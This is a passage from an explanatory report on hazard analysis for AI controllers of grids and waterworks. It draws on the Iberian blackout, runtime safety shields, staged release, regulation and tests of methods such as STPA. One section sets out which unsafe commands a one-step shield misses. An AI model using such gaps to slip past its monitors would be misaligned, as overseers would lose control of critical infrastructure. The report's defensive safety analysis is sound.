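| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The operators' response to the oscillations worked, but it left the voltage higher. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports that they reconnected 11 lines. Reducing exports had lightened the load on the lines, and a lightly loaded high-voltage line can supply more reactive power than it uses.

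The renewable plants then made the problem worse because their rules had them run at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed stayed in proportion to the power they generated, regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the 500 MW reduction changed the reactive power by about 100 megavars. The generation lost near Granada had been absorbing another 165 megavars. With less reactive power being absorbed, the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected to protect themselves, which reduced absorption again.

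Operators had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power. Only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage, was in use at 12:32. Staff had disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and had to reconnect them by hand. The panel judged that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds.

The automatic defence plans in both countries worked as designed, but their designers had planned for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. The plans disconnected customers, which helps in a shortage but, according to Albustami and Taha, also helped raise the voltage in the last minute.

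The hazard list for the town's grid controller doesn't include high voltage. Reconnecting a line makes an overload less likely, so the Spanish operators' action would look safe in almost any circumstances to an analyst using that list.

Standard security checks have a similar gap. Albustami and Taha point out that these checks usually calculate where flows and voltages will settle after a failure, and leave out the relays inside power plants that may disconnect the plant before then. Some plants in Spain had set these relays to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, states that its daily calculations assumed that all generators met their obligations. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the generators, but the panel also found that several large conventional plants had provided less voltage support than required, and so less than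 the operator's calculations had assumed.

### Ranking hazards without failure data

Analysts usually rank hazards by multiplying each one's likelihood by its severity. For a learned controller, the likelihood is very hard to estimate. If a controller makes *n* independent decisions and none is dangerous, an analyst can be 95% confident that its rate of dangerous decisions is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the analyst needs about 30,000 decisions without a dangerous one, in conditions like those the controller will face, and has to repeat the test after the controller is retrained.

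Historical records don't help much with rare cascades. ENTSO-E calls the Iberian blackout the first of its kind in Europe, so an estimate based on past blackouts caused by high voltage would have been close to zero. Yet Power Magazine reports that the panel found the root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 grid incident in south-east Europe. An analyst might have noticed that warning by reading how past blackouts developed, but not by only counting them.

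When analysts have no usable estimate of likelihood, they can rank hazards by severity and by the time available to intervene. Here are five of the town's scenarios, using an invented figure for the hospital's backup time.

| Scenario | Worst outcome | Time to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| The controller closes a line while a crew is working on it | Death | None |
| It disconnects a circuit that feeds a hospital | Death | Hours, if the backup generator starts |
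| It opens a line while the others have no room | Long blackout | 10 minutes |
| The operator approves a generator change too late | Long blackout | 10 minutes |
| It disconnects customers needlessly | Some hours without power | Minutes, then the harm has begun |

The hazard to the crew ranks first because the outcome is fatal and nobody can step in. Some safeguards are also too slow for the times in the time column. An alarm to the operator would not help the crew, and it would have helped little in Spain during those 38 seconds.

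Analysts can then count how many scenarios each safeguard covers. An agreement with factories to cut their power automatically at minute 8 of an overload can protect the town against both blackout scenarios and against a controller that does nothing. A lock that prevents anyone from closing a line while a crew is on it covers only one scenario, but it should still come first because it saves lives. Counting works better for choosing among safeguards against similar harms. It also has the same weakness as MILTON's 363 risks, since an analyst can make any safeguard look better by splitting one scenario it covers into five.

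### The case for numbers anyway

An analyst who ranks by severity alone still makes guesses about likelihood. She leaves out a meteor strike on the control room because she thinks it too unlikely to matter, and nobody can challenge that judgement if she never writes it down. A company also has to compare hazards with costs, and it cannot decide from a rating of "severe" alone whether to spend 50,000 or five million.

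A rough estimate of a hazard's probability is sometimes enough to decide whether to buy a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs 50,000 euros a year and would prevent a blackout costing 20 million. On cost alone, it is worth buying if the chance of that blackout exceeds 50,000/20,000,000, or one in 400 a year. If the company's engineers disagree over whether the chance is one in 50 or one in 200, the safeguard is worth buying either way. If their estimates run from one in 50 to one in 5,000, they need to narrow that range before they can decide on this basis.

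Parts of many scenarios can also be measured. In the town, the number of trips caused by late approvals depends on how often a line is overloaded and how long operators take to approve, so the company can estimate it from its logs without understanding the learned policy. If there are 12 overloads of 20 MW a year and 40% of approvals take longer than the permitted three minutes, the company should expect about five trips a year (12 × 0.4 = 4.8).

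Probability estimates are least reliable when one failure makes the next more likely. In Spain, each disconnection raised the voltage at the remaining plants, so multiplying the plants' separate failure rates would have given a figure that was far too small. A reasonable compromise is to calculate probabilities where the company has records, and to rank hazards by severity and time where they depend on how the policy behaves in unfamiliar conditions.

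### Limiting what the controller may do

The most reliable limit is to give the AI controller no access to a command. If the hospital has its own circuit and the controller has no connection to that circuit's switch, it cannot cut the hospital off, however badly it was trained. The company can also restrict commands that the controller does need. Besides the 10 MW cap on unapproved generator changes, it might let the controller have only one line open at a time. A simple device outside the AI system should enforce these limits, so that retraining cannot weaken them.

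Limits also block some good commands. On some evenings, opening two lines may be the best way to relieve an overload, but the limit will force the controller to use a worse option. The company accepts these small, frequent losses to avoid a rare, large one, and it should check from time to time that they are still small.

### Malik's runtime shield

A runtime shield, unlike a fixed limit, checks each command against the current state of the grid. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested such a shield on simulated grids. A learned policy proposes an action, and the shield simulates the grid one step ahead. The shield rejects the action if any line's predicted loading (its flow divided by its limit) is too high.

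Malik's main text describes a shield that looks for the safe action closest to the one proposed. The appendix describes a simpler shield, which rejects any action that would load a line above 0.98 and does nothing instead. The appendix also limits the controller to doing nothing or disconnecting one line. It is unclear which version produced the results.

The policies were trained on a small grid. The "two-level" policy sets broad goals for the grid, and a separate layer carries them out. In the hardest test, Malik forced a line out of service and ran each controller 20 times, for up to 200 steps.

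| Controller, small grid with a line out | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Average rejections per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Ordinary policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield roughly tripled the ordinary policy's survival time, a large gain for a check that needs no retraining. But peak loading still averaged 1.14, well over the limit the shield was supposed to enforce. Losing a line can cause an overload by itself, and the shield cannot choose a safe action if none is available. Doing nothing is not a safe fallback when the grid is already overloaded.

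Malik concludes that the two-level policy and the shield are both essential, but the table doesn't show that the shield is. The shield rejected only five of the two-level policy's actions in 20 runs (0.25 per run), so most of the benefit seems to have come from the policy. Malik doesn't report how the policy performed without the shield when a line was lost, or how long the grid would have survived if the controller had never acted.

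Malik then moved the controllers to a larger grid without retraining them.

| Controller, large grid | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Average rejections per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Shield without the two-level policy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Two-level policy without shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

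Every controller, including the ordinary policy with no shield, lasted to the end of the test. This is encouraging for moving policies between grids, but the test was too easy to show that a shield helps. Malik nevertheless writes that ordinary policies broke down under stress on both grids. The study is a single-author preprint that still contains a note about replacing its figures, so it needs to be repeated independently before anyone relies on its numbers.

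### What a shield cannot catch

The town's STPA lists 14 unsafe control actions. A shield that checks only line loading would clearly catch four of them:

- raising northern output during an overload
- opening a line when the others have no room
- opening a line before closing its replacement
- reconnecting customers while the line would still overload

The shield might catch a fifth case, stopping a generator change too early, if the controller has to issue a command to stop. It would miss the others. Closing a line while a crew is working on it does not overload anything, and disconnecting a hospital lowers the loading. When the controller fails to act or acts too late, the shield has no command to reject in time.

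A badly designed shield can also block the right command. For example, suppose the town's line is carrying 120 MW, over its limit of 100 MW, and the controller orders a generator change that would clear the overload. A shield that predicts only one minute ahead rejects the command because the line would still be carrying 115 MW. The shield should compare its prediction with what would happen if the controller did nothing, and reject only commands that would make matters worse.

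Looking only one step ahead also misses slower harm, as Malik acknowledges for overloads that take time to spread. On the three lines with a 130 MW limit, a shield would allow the controller to open one because the other two would carry 120 MW each. If lightning then took out a second line, the last would have to carry 240 MW, and the overload could bring down the grid. The AlphaZero demonstration handled this better by checking that the grid would survive another loss after the switching. The shield also needs its own readings, because if it uses the same delayed telemetry as the policy, it will approve commands based on conditions that have since changed.

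High voltage requires a different calculation. Albustami and Taha's method predicts the voltage at each plant's relay during the seconds before the plant could trip, and searches for a fast correction. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that caused a further trip within that time. The method needs data about the relays, and where the data are missing it identifies the plants it cannot declare safe. A shield that flags such plants would be more useful than one that assumes every plant meets the rules.

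### Falling back, and releasing in stages

Nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommend a fallback for any process that AI runs. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises companies to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI system's performance falls below a set threshold. (Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment.) The agencies also suggest that supplier contracts specify when operators can switch AI features off.

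A fallback has to take over the network in whatever state the AI controller leaves it. Suppose a company has three lines, each with a limit of 110 MW, and lets them carry 240 MW in total because its AI controller can reduce the flow quickly if a line fails. Without such a controller, the N-1 rule would allow 20 MW less. If the controller goes offline, the company has to cut 20 MW at once, possibly at the busiest time of day. The fallback cannot support the extra capacity that justified buying the controller, so the company needs a plan for giving up that capacity quickly.

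Operators also need to practise running equipment by hand, a skill that CISA and its partners warn staff may lose if they rely on AI. Restoring the Iberian grid was hard even for professionals, and several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed. The ENTSO-E panel recommended realistic restart tests every three years. A waterworks could similarly run without its AI controller for one shift each month, when demand is low and an experienced operator is present.

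Staged release lets a company find problems while the controller can do little damage. The agencies recommend starting on test equipment, moving to more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then testing in live operation. For the town, the live stages might be:

1. The controller makes proposals that nobody carries out, and engineers compare them with what the operators did.
2. Operators see the proposals and may approve them.
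3. The controller makes small generator changes alone.
4. It gets wider limits, one command at a time.

If the controller makes 20 proposals a day in the first stage, a year without a dangerous one would put the rate of dangerous proposals below about one in 2,400, provided the proposals are independent and the year is typical. Three months would be much weaker evidence, because there would be fewer proposals and the trial could miss some conditions. A trial from April to June, for example, would include no winter evenings. The company should decide in advance what would send the controller back a stage, and name somebody with the authority to do it.

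These safeguards all act around a trained controller. The controls that Salmon and colleagues proposed for the imagined combat aircraft, which apply to developers and inside the AI system, would start earlier. A grid company could review the reward before training, limit what the policy can learn to propose, and record every update until it retires the controller. A shield that rejects 20 proposals a day is a sign that something went wrong earlier, and the engineers should correct the training rather than get used to the rejections.

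### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout a system's life, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The systems must also meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must identify foreseeable risks, but the Act does not prescribe STPA or any other method for doing so.

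These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

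The law firm also notes that not every AI system in these sectors counts as high-risk. A company might argue that a pump scheduler it bought to save electricity is not a safety component, although pumping at night could affect how well the chlorine works. A hazard analysis should trace how the scheduler affects the water, whether or not it legally counts as a safety component.

The CISA guidance, published in December 2025, is voluntary. It is more direct than the Act about language models, saying they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. It advises companies to limit AI control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says that current international AI standards are mostly written for office computing,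 so utilities may not find a suitable standard to follow.

Its advice on human involvement need not conflict with the lesson of the Iberian blackout, where people were too slow, because automatic control does not have to be AI. The ENTSO-E panel's recommendations, also voluntary, include switching shunt reactors automatically. A reactor that connects when the voltage passes a set level needs a rule about as short as the one for the town's water tank, and CISA and its partners advise companies to consider such established technology before turning to AI.

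## How accurate the methods are when tested

The EU's AI Act lets companies choose their method of hazard analysis, so a company deciding between STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS would want to know which finds more of the real hazards. Researchers test this by asking people to apply a method to a description of a system, then comparing the hazards they find with a list written by experts. So far all three methods have done only moderately well, and the scores need careful interpretation.

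### Hits, misses and false alarms

The experts' list is the benchmark. Suppose experts wrote a list for the invented waterworks, and an analyst then studied the plant without seeing the list. Every possible entry falls into one of four groups from signal detection theory, a way of scoring yes-or-no judgements.

| | On the experts' list | Not on the experts' list |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst lists it | Hit (H) | False alarm (F) |
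| The analyst does not list it | Miss (M) | Correct rejection (C) |

The hit rate, H/(H + M), is the share of the experts' hazards that the analyst found. The false alarm rate, F/(F + C), is the share of non-hazards that she listed. Either rate is easy to improve if the other is allowed to worsen. Listing every hazard she can think of will give an analyst many hits, and listing none will give her no false alarms.

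The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four numbers:

MCC = (H × C − F × M) / √[(H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M)].

The score comparing an analyst's list with the benchmark runs from +1 for an exact match, through 0 for no relationship, to −1 when the analyst gets everything wrong. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) classifies 0.2 as weak, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong. It gives a hit rate above 80% and a false alarm rate below 20% as the acceptable levels.

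Suppose the experts list 100 hazards, and the analyst finds 50 of them and adds 20 that are not on their list. To calculate the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the researchers also need to know how many non-hazards she correctly left out.

| Correct rejections assumed | False alarm rate | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | 0.31 |
| 380 | 5% | 0.52 |
| Without limit | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0.60 |

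Her list is the same in every row, but whether she looks fairly weak or moderately good depends on how many non-hazards the researchers assume a waterworks has. Nobody knows the real number, because people could keep inventing non-hazards indefinitely.

Researchers can calculate a definite accuracy figure when participants choose from a fixed set of answers. In the 2023 accident-analysis study, participants placed each cause of an accident on one of eight levels of the system. A matching answer counted as one hit and seven correct rejections. When participants drew links between causes, one matching link could add up to 35 correct rejections. The paper attributes its low false alarm rates to this way of counting.

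Precision, H/(H + F), avoids the problem because it needs no count of non-hazards. The waterworks analyst's precision is 50/70, or 71%, so about three in ten of her entries are not on the experts' list. Her hit rate of 50% means that she missed half the hazards on that list. The accident-analysis paper favors the MCC over measures that leave out correct rejections, which is reasonable if the number of correct rejections is meaningful. For an open-ended list of hazards, precision and the hit rate seem more useful.

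The scorer also has to decide what counts as a match. If the experts wrote "readings reach the operators late" and the analyst wrote "operators act on old data", a strict scorer would record a miss and a false alarm, and a lenient one would record a hit.

### STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS against a benchmark

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested all three methods in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*. Three groups of participants applied the methods on two occasions. The researchers measured reliability by comparing participants' second results with their first, and validity by comparing their results with a benchmark.

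STPA produced the longest list of risks, but some of the extra entries may be false alarms, so the list's length doesn't show that STPA is more accurate. Reliability and validity were weak to moderate for all three methods, with no statistically significant difference between them. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so this result doesn't prove that the methods are equally good.

Two of the researchers had some reason to hope for a different result, because Stanton helped to invent EAST-BL and Salmon helped to invent Net-HARMS. That makes the finding that neither method beat STPA a little more credible. The finding also agrees with the group's 2021 verdict on Net-HARMS, though two studies by the same researchers are not independent confirmation.

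STPA did better in a study of hazardous manual tasks, such as heavy lifting. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared Net-HARMS, EAST-BL, FRAM and STPA on a hypothetical workplace. STPA had the highest hit rate and MCC, and the second-lowest false alarm rate.

However, only one analyst used each method, so STPA may have come first because its analyst was the best of the four. Even if all four methods were equally good, STPA would have had a one in four chance of coming first. Having several analysts use each method would help separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. Hulme and colleagues' study, which had groups of participants, found no clear winner, so the evidence that STPA is the most accurate method is still weak.

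### When the benchmark is wrong

In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared two groups' results with an expert analysis. Individual participants in both groups did poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the groups' analyses.

Dallat and Salmon, two of the method's inventors, wrote the benchmark, and subject experts reviewed it. Because such a benchmark partly measures whether participants think like the inventors, the researchers asked an expert to examine the false alarms. Some looked like credible risks missing from the benchmark.

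An omission of this kind can change a score considerably. Suppose 10 of the waterworks analyst's 20 false alarms turn out to be real hazards. The benchmark then grows to 110 hazards, of which she found 60, and 10 false alarms remain. With 80 correct rejections, her MCC rises from 0.31 to 0.45 with no change to her analysis. The correction is slightly one-sided because checking her false alarms can reveal hazards that she found and the experts missed, but not hazards that everybody missed.

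Hazard analysis methods can be tested against records of real accidents, which don't depend on anyone's foresight. The developers' first test of Net-HARMS used such records. But they cover only what has already happened, so a waterworks that has never had an AI controller has no record of accidents involving one.

### Would the same analyst write the same list again?

An analyst whose answers change from month to month cannot be right every time. The 2023 accident-analysis study examined this in more detail than the others. It tested three methods for analysing past accidents rather than hazard analysis, but one of them, STAMP-CAST, uses the same accident model as STPA. The other two are AcciMap, which arranges an accident's causes by level, from equipment up to government, and links them, and AcciNet, which attaches the causes to a network of tasks.

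Thirty safety practitioners and researchers received training, practised on the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster, and then spent an hour applying each method to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian. They repeated the analyses four weeks later. The study compared each person's first and second analyses, then compared the second analyses of ten of the more experienced participants with each other.

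| Method | MCC, same person four weeks apart (mean) | MCC, two different people (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

With all three methods, only a little over half of people's second answers matched their first, even though the researchers had given them the list of causes and they only had to place and classify or link them. Finding causes from scratch would have left more room for variation.

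People analysing the same crash agreed most when they used STAMP-CAST. The paper suggests that the control structure and the simple list of control failures helped them to agree. That may be right, but everyone in the test received the same finished diagram. In practice, analysts have to draw their own, and Carlucci and colleagues expected these to differ. STAMP-CAST's users also had only 17 causes to place, compared with 37 for AcciMap and 35 for AcciNet.

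AcciMap's links were the hardest part to reproduce. When people repeated their own analysis, the average hit rate was 36% for links and 76% for placing causes on levels. The paper also cites a healthcare study by Igene, Johnson and Long, in which three teams using AcciMap drew 15, 31 and 21 links for what was meant to be the same analysis.

This is a warning for EAST-BL and Net-HARMS, which derive their risks from links. If analysts disagreed that much about a waterworks, and each link produced 4.4 risks as in the Hawk study, their totals would range from 66 to 136. (Links between causes may be harder to agree on than links that carry information, because someone can check whether a technician really telephones the control room.)

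### Pooling several analysts

Suppose three analysts work separately and each has a 50% chance of finding any given hazard. The chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so together they find 87.5% of the hazards. Their false alarms also add up, so if each analyst reports 20 false alarms and none overlap, the combined list has 60.

| | One analyst | Three analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Hits out of 100, on average | 50 | 87.5 |
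| False alarms | 20 | 60 |
| Precision | 71% | 59% |
| MCC, with 100 possible non-hazards | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| MCC, with 400 possible non-hazards | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Whether pooling improves the MCC depends on the number of non-hazards, which nobody knows. A company would do better to compare the time spent on extra false alarms with the number of extra hazards found. If a meeting needs 15 minutes to dismiss a false alarm, the 40 extra ones take ten hours. Pooling also finds about 37 more real hazards, which is well worth ten hours for a water supply.

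The 87.5% also assumes that the analysts miss hazards independently of one another. Suppose half the hazards are easy, and each analyst finds 90% of them, while half are hard, and each analyst finds 10%. One analyst still finds 50% overall. Three analysts together find nearly all the easy hazards but only 27% of the hard ones, or about 64% overall. Three chemical engineers from the same plant may well miss the same problem with the night shift, so adding an operator would help the company more than adding a fourth engineer.

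According to the accident-analysis paper, combining unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as hits. One way to reduce the false alarms is to keep only the hazards that at least two of the three analysts listed. If each analyst has the original 50% chance of finding each hazard, this rule would remove all 60 false alarms, because no two analysts shared one. It would also reduce the hits from 87.5 to 50 by discarding every hazard that only one analyst noticed. An entry that appears on only one list should get a second look before anyone deletes it, particularly since some of the false alarms in Dallat and colleagues' study looked credible.

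Dallat's thesis, *More than People, Equipment and Environment* (2018), tested Net-HARMS with outdoor-activity practitioners and human factors researchers. It likewise found that using several analysts was central to identifying the most credible risks. The expected gain from adding analysts depends on their writing their lists before they talk, because if the most senior engineer speaks first, the others may repeat her list. The Avola workshops are a good model because participants worked alone before comparing notes.

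Researchers are still validating the methods. In July 2026, Outdoors Queensland's *New PhD Scholarship at USC* advertised a project to apply and validate a digital version of Net-HARMS.

### What mining staff made of the methods

A company also needs a method its staff can use. In *Evaluating the use of systems thinking methods in healthcare*, Read, Hulme and colleagues (2025) trained 67 healthcare workers in Net-HARMS and AcciMap and followed them for six months. They describe the existing evidence on the usefulness and uptake of such methods as limited.

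Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, from the University of Queensland and the University of Pittsburgh, asked mining staff to try four methods on automated equipment. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining* describes their three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine industry participants. One workshop examined driverless haul trucks, another automated underground longwall mining, and the third a remotely controlled coal processing plant.

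Two of the methods were STPA and FMECA, the variant of FMEA that concentrates on critical failures. The third was HAZID, a guided discussion of what could go wrong. The fourth was Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER), in which the analyst lists the ways people might respond to a situation, such as following the procedure, copying a colleague, guessing or putting the job off. The analyst then considers what each response would lead to.

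Participants rated the methods from 1 to 5.

| Method | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

The ratings are participants' opinions, and nobody compared their results with a benchmark. The highest and lowest effectiveness ratings differ by only about a quarter of a point. Participants rated SAfER highest, although none of the workshops completed a SAfER analysis. Every workshop tried the methods in the same order, for about 75 minutes each, with STPA last, so STPA's low score for ease of learning may partly reflect fatigue. The sample was small and voluntary, and the researchers did not collect the haulage group's post-workshop surveys.

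Hassall and colleagues thought that STPA might come out ahead with more data, because participants agreed more closely about its effectiveness. They measured agreement with an entropy ratio, which is 0 if everyone gives the same rating and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all five ratings. This measure ignores how far apart the answers are. A group split equally between ratings of 3 and 4 scores 0.43, the same as a group split equally between 1 and 5. The agreement about STPA therefore only weakly supports the forecast.

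The participants' comments are more useful than the scores. They said HAZID depended on people who knew a system's history, which made it hard to apply to new systems. They found FMECA hard to apply to interactions between people and automation. They liked STPA's control diagram because drawing it as a group helped them agree on how the system worked. The researchers concluded that no method was enough alone. They suggested starting with an STPA-style diagram and, for a new system, using it to build an FMECA table, then adding SAfER's questions about how people behave.

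At the waterworks, the diagram would show that the operators can overrule the dosing controller, the table would cover a failed analyser, and SAfER would prompt analysts to consider that a new operator might copy the previous shift. The hybrid seems sensible, but Hassall and colleagues had not yet tested it.

### Language models as analysts

Large language models can produce a long list of hazards in minutes, which appeals to companies without a safety engineer. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with an STPA of a chatbot that recommends walking trails in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*. They chose an everyday application to argue that many "unintended consequences" of AI products are foreseeable.

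The model suggested people and organisations with a stake in the product, then what each valued and could lose. The analysis covered 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Going through all the losses took the model a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then merged the hazards into 50, while a person supervised how finely to divide them, so counting the raw output would have overstated the number of hazards about 23-fold.

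Some of the results were useful, such as the hazard that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas, which the researchers had not thought of. Others misapplied STPA. One "hazard" was the lack of a central monitoring dashboard, which is a missing safeguard and steers the designers towards building a dashboard. Hong and colleagues did add one to their design, and later steps of the analysis showed that nothing ensured an operator would look at it. One unsafe control action was that "delayed control actions" can cause inefficiency and frustration, which doesn't specify when a delay would matter. The 2023 attempt at STPA with ChatGPT had produced similar confusion between causes and commands.

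GPT-4o is now an old model, so its particular mistakes may not recur in newer ones. Hong and colleagues' paper argues for an approach and does not score the model's list against one written by experts. It shows that a model can speed up the work and suggest things people had missed, but not what share of the hazards the model finds.

A fair test would have to report more than the hit rate. Suppose a model lists 1,000 distinct hazards for the waterworks, including 90 of the experts' 100. Its hit rate is 90%, far above the analyst's 50%, but its precision is only 9%. At five minutes each, an engineer would need about 76 hours, or nearly two working weeks, to check the other 910 entries. Some may be real hazards that the experts missed, so she cannot delete them unchecked. The testers should also use an unpublished benchmark, since a published one might have been in the model's training data.

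Three runs of the same model are less independent than three analysts, because they share their training and probably many of their blind spots, so the calculation with easy and hard hazards is a better guide than the 87.5%. A model is more useful alongside people who know the plant. Its training data may include failures elsewhere that they have never heard of, while they know local details such as which alarm the night shift ignores. Hong and colleagues also leave decisions about relevance and importance to the developers. The waterworks staff should write their own lists before they see the model's, or they may spend the meeting correcting its entries and never mention the alarm.

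## How far the analysis can anticipate systems not yet built

Benchmark tests measure how well analysts assess a system that can be described accurately. When the AI controller is still a proposal, the description may be wrong, so an analyst can apply the method correctly and still analyse a plant that is never built as described.

### The envisioned-world problem

Suppose a water company plans to install an AI controller for chlorine dosing. Its analyst writes that operators will compare each dose with the analyser's reading, as they do now. A year after installation, the doses have nearly always been right, so the managers have given the operators a second plant to watch, and the operators now look at the dose only twice a shift. The analyst's description was accurate when she wrote it, but it no longer is, because installing the controller changed how the operators work.

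New technology changes the work it enters, so a description of that work made beforehand is partly wrong. Researchers call this the envisioned-world problem. Dekker and Woods faced it in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), which studied a plan for air traffic control that no country had put into practice. *Addressing the envisioned world problem* (Miller and Feigh, 2019) summarises four weaknesses that Dekker and Woods later identified in descriptions of future work. The last column applies these weaknesses to the dosing controller.

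| Weakness | Meaning | Possible case at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | People hold different versions of how the change will affect the work | Managers expect fewer operators, and operators expect better tools |
| Lack of grounding | The description conflicts with what research shows about people and technology | The plan assumes that operators stay alert through months without a fault |
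| Underspecification | The description is vague about much of the work | Nobody has decided who sets the dose while the analyser is being cleaned |
| Overconfidence | Advocates expect the effects they predicted and no others | The budget counts the savings and leaves out retraining |

Miller and Feigh give several examples of tools that fitted the work badly. Air traffic controllers rejected electronic versions of their paper flight strips, and astronauts made little use of electronic checklists. Electronic medical records took doctors longer to fill in and interfered with their conversations with patients. People also invent workarounds for awkward tools, which makes the real system differ more from the planned one.

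Miller and Feigh recommend studying the existing work before choosing the technology, because many of its constraints will still apply. Physical constraints are the easiest to carry forward, so an analyst can trust a predicted physical delay more than a predicted habit. A signal between Earth and Mars takes at least four minutes each way, whatever software the astronauts use. In 2050, chlorine will still need time to disinfect water, and a large generator will still need time to change its output.

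### What would count as success

People can mean three different things when they say that an early hazard analysis works, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The analysis finds gaps in the design early | The designers confirm that the gaps are real and still have time to close them |
| It lists plausible hazards | People who know the work, and did not write the list, agree that the hazards could occur and find few serious ones missing |
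| It predicts what will happen | Somebody builds the system roughly as described, and independent records show the predicted events and few serious surprises |

Design gaps are the easiest to demonstrate because the evidence already exists. For example, Carlucci and colleagues questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay was short enough, given how quickly coding agents act. Anyone can check this by comparing the delay with the agents' speed, without waiting for an accident. Plausible hazards are harder to verify. Even for existing systems, analysts have done only moderately well when their results are compared with expert lists.

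Prediction is the most demanding claim, and listing things that "may" happen isn't really prediction. Suppose an analyst lists 300 hazards for a waterworks, and over ten years the plant has 20 kinds of serious incident, 16 of them on her list. She has anticipated 80% of these kinds. The other 284 hazards on her list never occurred, but she wasn't wrong about them because she said only that they might.

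A forecast has to be specific enough that it could turn out to be false, such as "If operators review more than 50 proposals a shift, within six months they will miss at least half of the faulty ones." This forecast also gives the company a reason to count the proposals.

### Working controllers in an invented future

Dekker and Woods tested a proposal known as free flight, in which pilots would choose their own routes and take more responsibility for keeping their aircraft apart. Air traffic controllers would step in only in exceptional cases. The researchers recruited four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher, and prepared them with invented pages from future handbooks.

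The participants then looked at a radar picture of two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft had lost its radio just after reporting that it was starting to climb. Its altitude reporting had also failed, and it might land nearby or continue to its home base. The participants had to resolve the problem together under the new rules.

They considered several responses and found something wrong with each:

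- Taking every incoming aircraft under direct control would suddenly give the controllers too much to do, and might space the aircraft more widely than necessary.
- Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would flood the controllers with messages.
- Controlling only the aircraft at the front would leave controlled and uncontrolled aircraft in the same airspace, which could bring them closer together.
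- Warning the incoming pilots would achieve little, because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do.

One controller ended up asking whether they had to do anything at all.

Dekker and Woods conclude that supervising by exception puts people in a double bind. If air traffic controllers step in early, they have little evidence to justify it and have to restrict many aircraft. If they wait for the evidence, they may have no time to act. Dekker and Woods argue that training cannot remove this problem, and that an automatic alarm only moves the decision to the choice of threshold, which designers typically set too early or too late. They would rather have the machine show when a situation is becoming harder for it to handle.

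An operator who is allowed to interrupt the town's grid controller would face a similar choice. A display showing that the gas plant's spare output is shrinking would give her more time than an alarm that sounds when none is left. The company could make this improvement now, whether or not the forecast about her behaviour is right.

The researchers tested a handful of people with still pictures and no strict time limit, and chose incidents that would expose weaknesses. Their study therefore shows that the bind can arise, but not how often it would. Dekker and Woods argue that such a study is valid if its problems resemble those of the future system and its participants bring real expertise. The participants clearly had the expertise. Deciding whether the problems were the right ones requires a judgement about the future, but the researchers reduced the guesswork by choosing events such as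 radio failures and thunderstorms, which can occur with any technology.

### The road-traffic study as a forecast

McLean and colleagues describe their study of MILTON, the imagined AI road manager, as forecasting. The study is useful as a list of design gaps but much weaker as a prediction.

One reason is that, as at the waterworks, a broken link represents only information that does not arrive. A forecast of how MILTON will fail also has to cover false information sent over a working link, such as a faulty gauge reporting that a flooded road is dry. It has to cover bad goals too, since MILTON could receive correct information about the flood and still send delivery vans through because its goal gives too much weight to punctuality.

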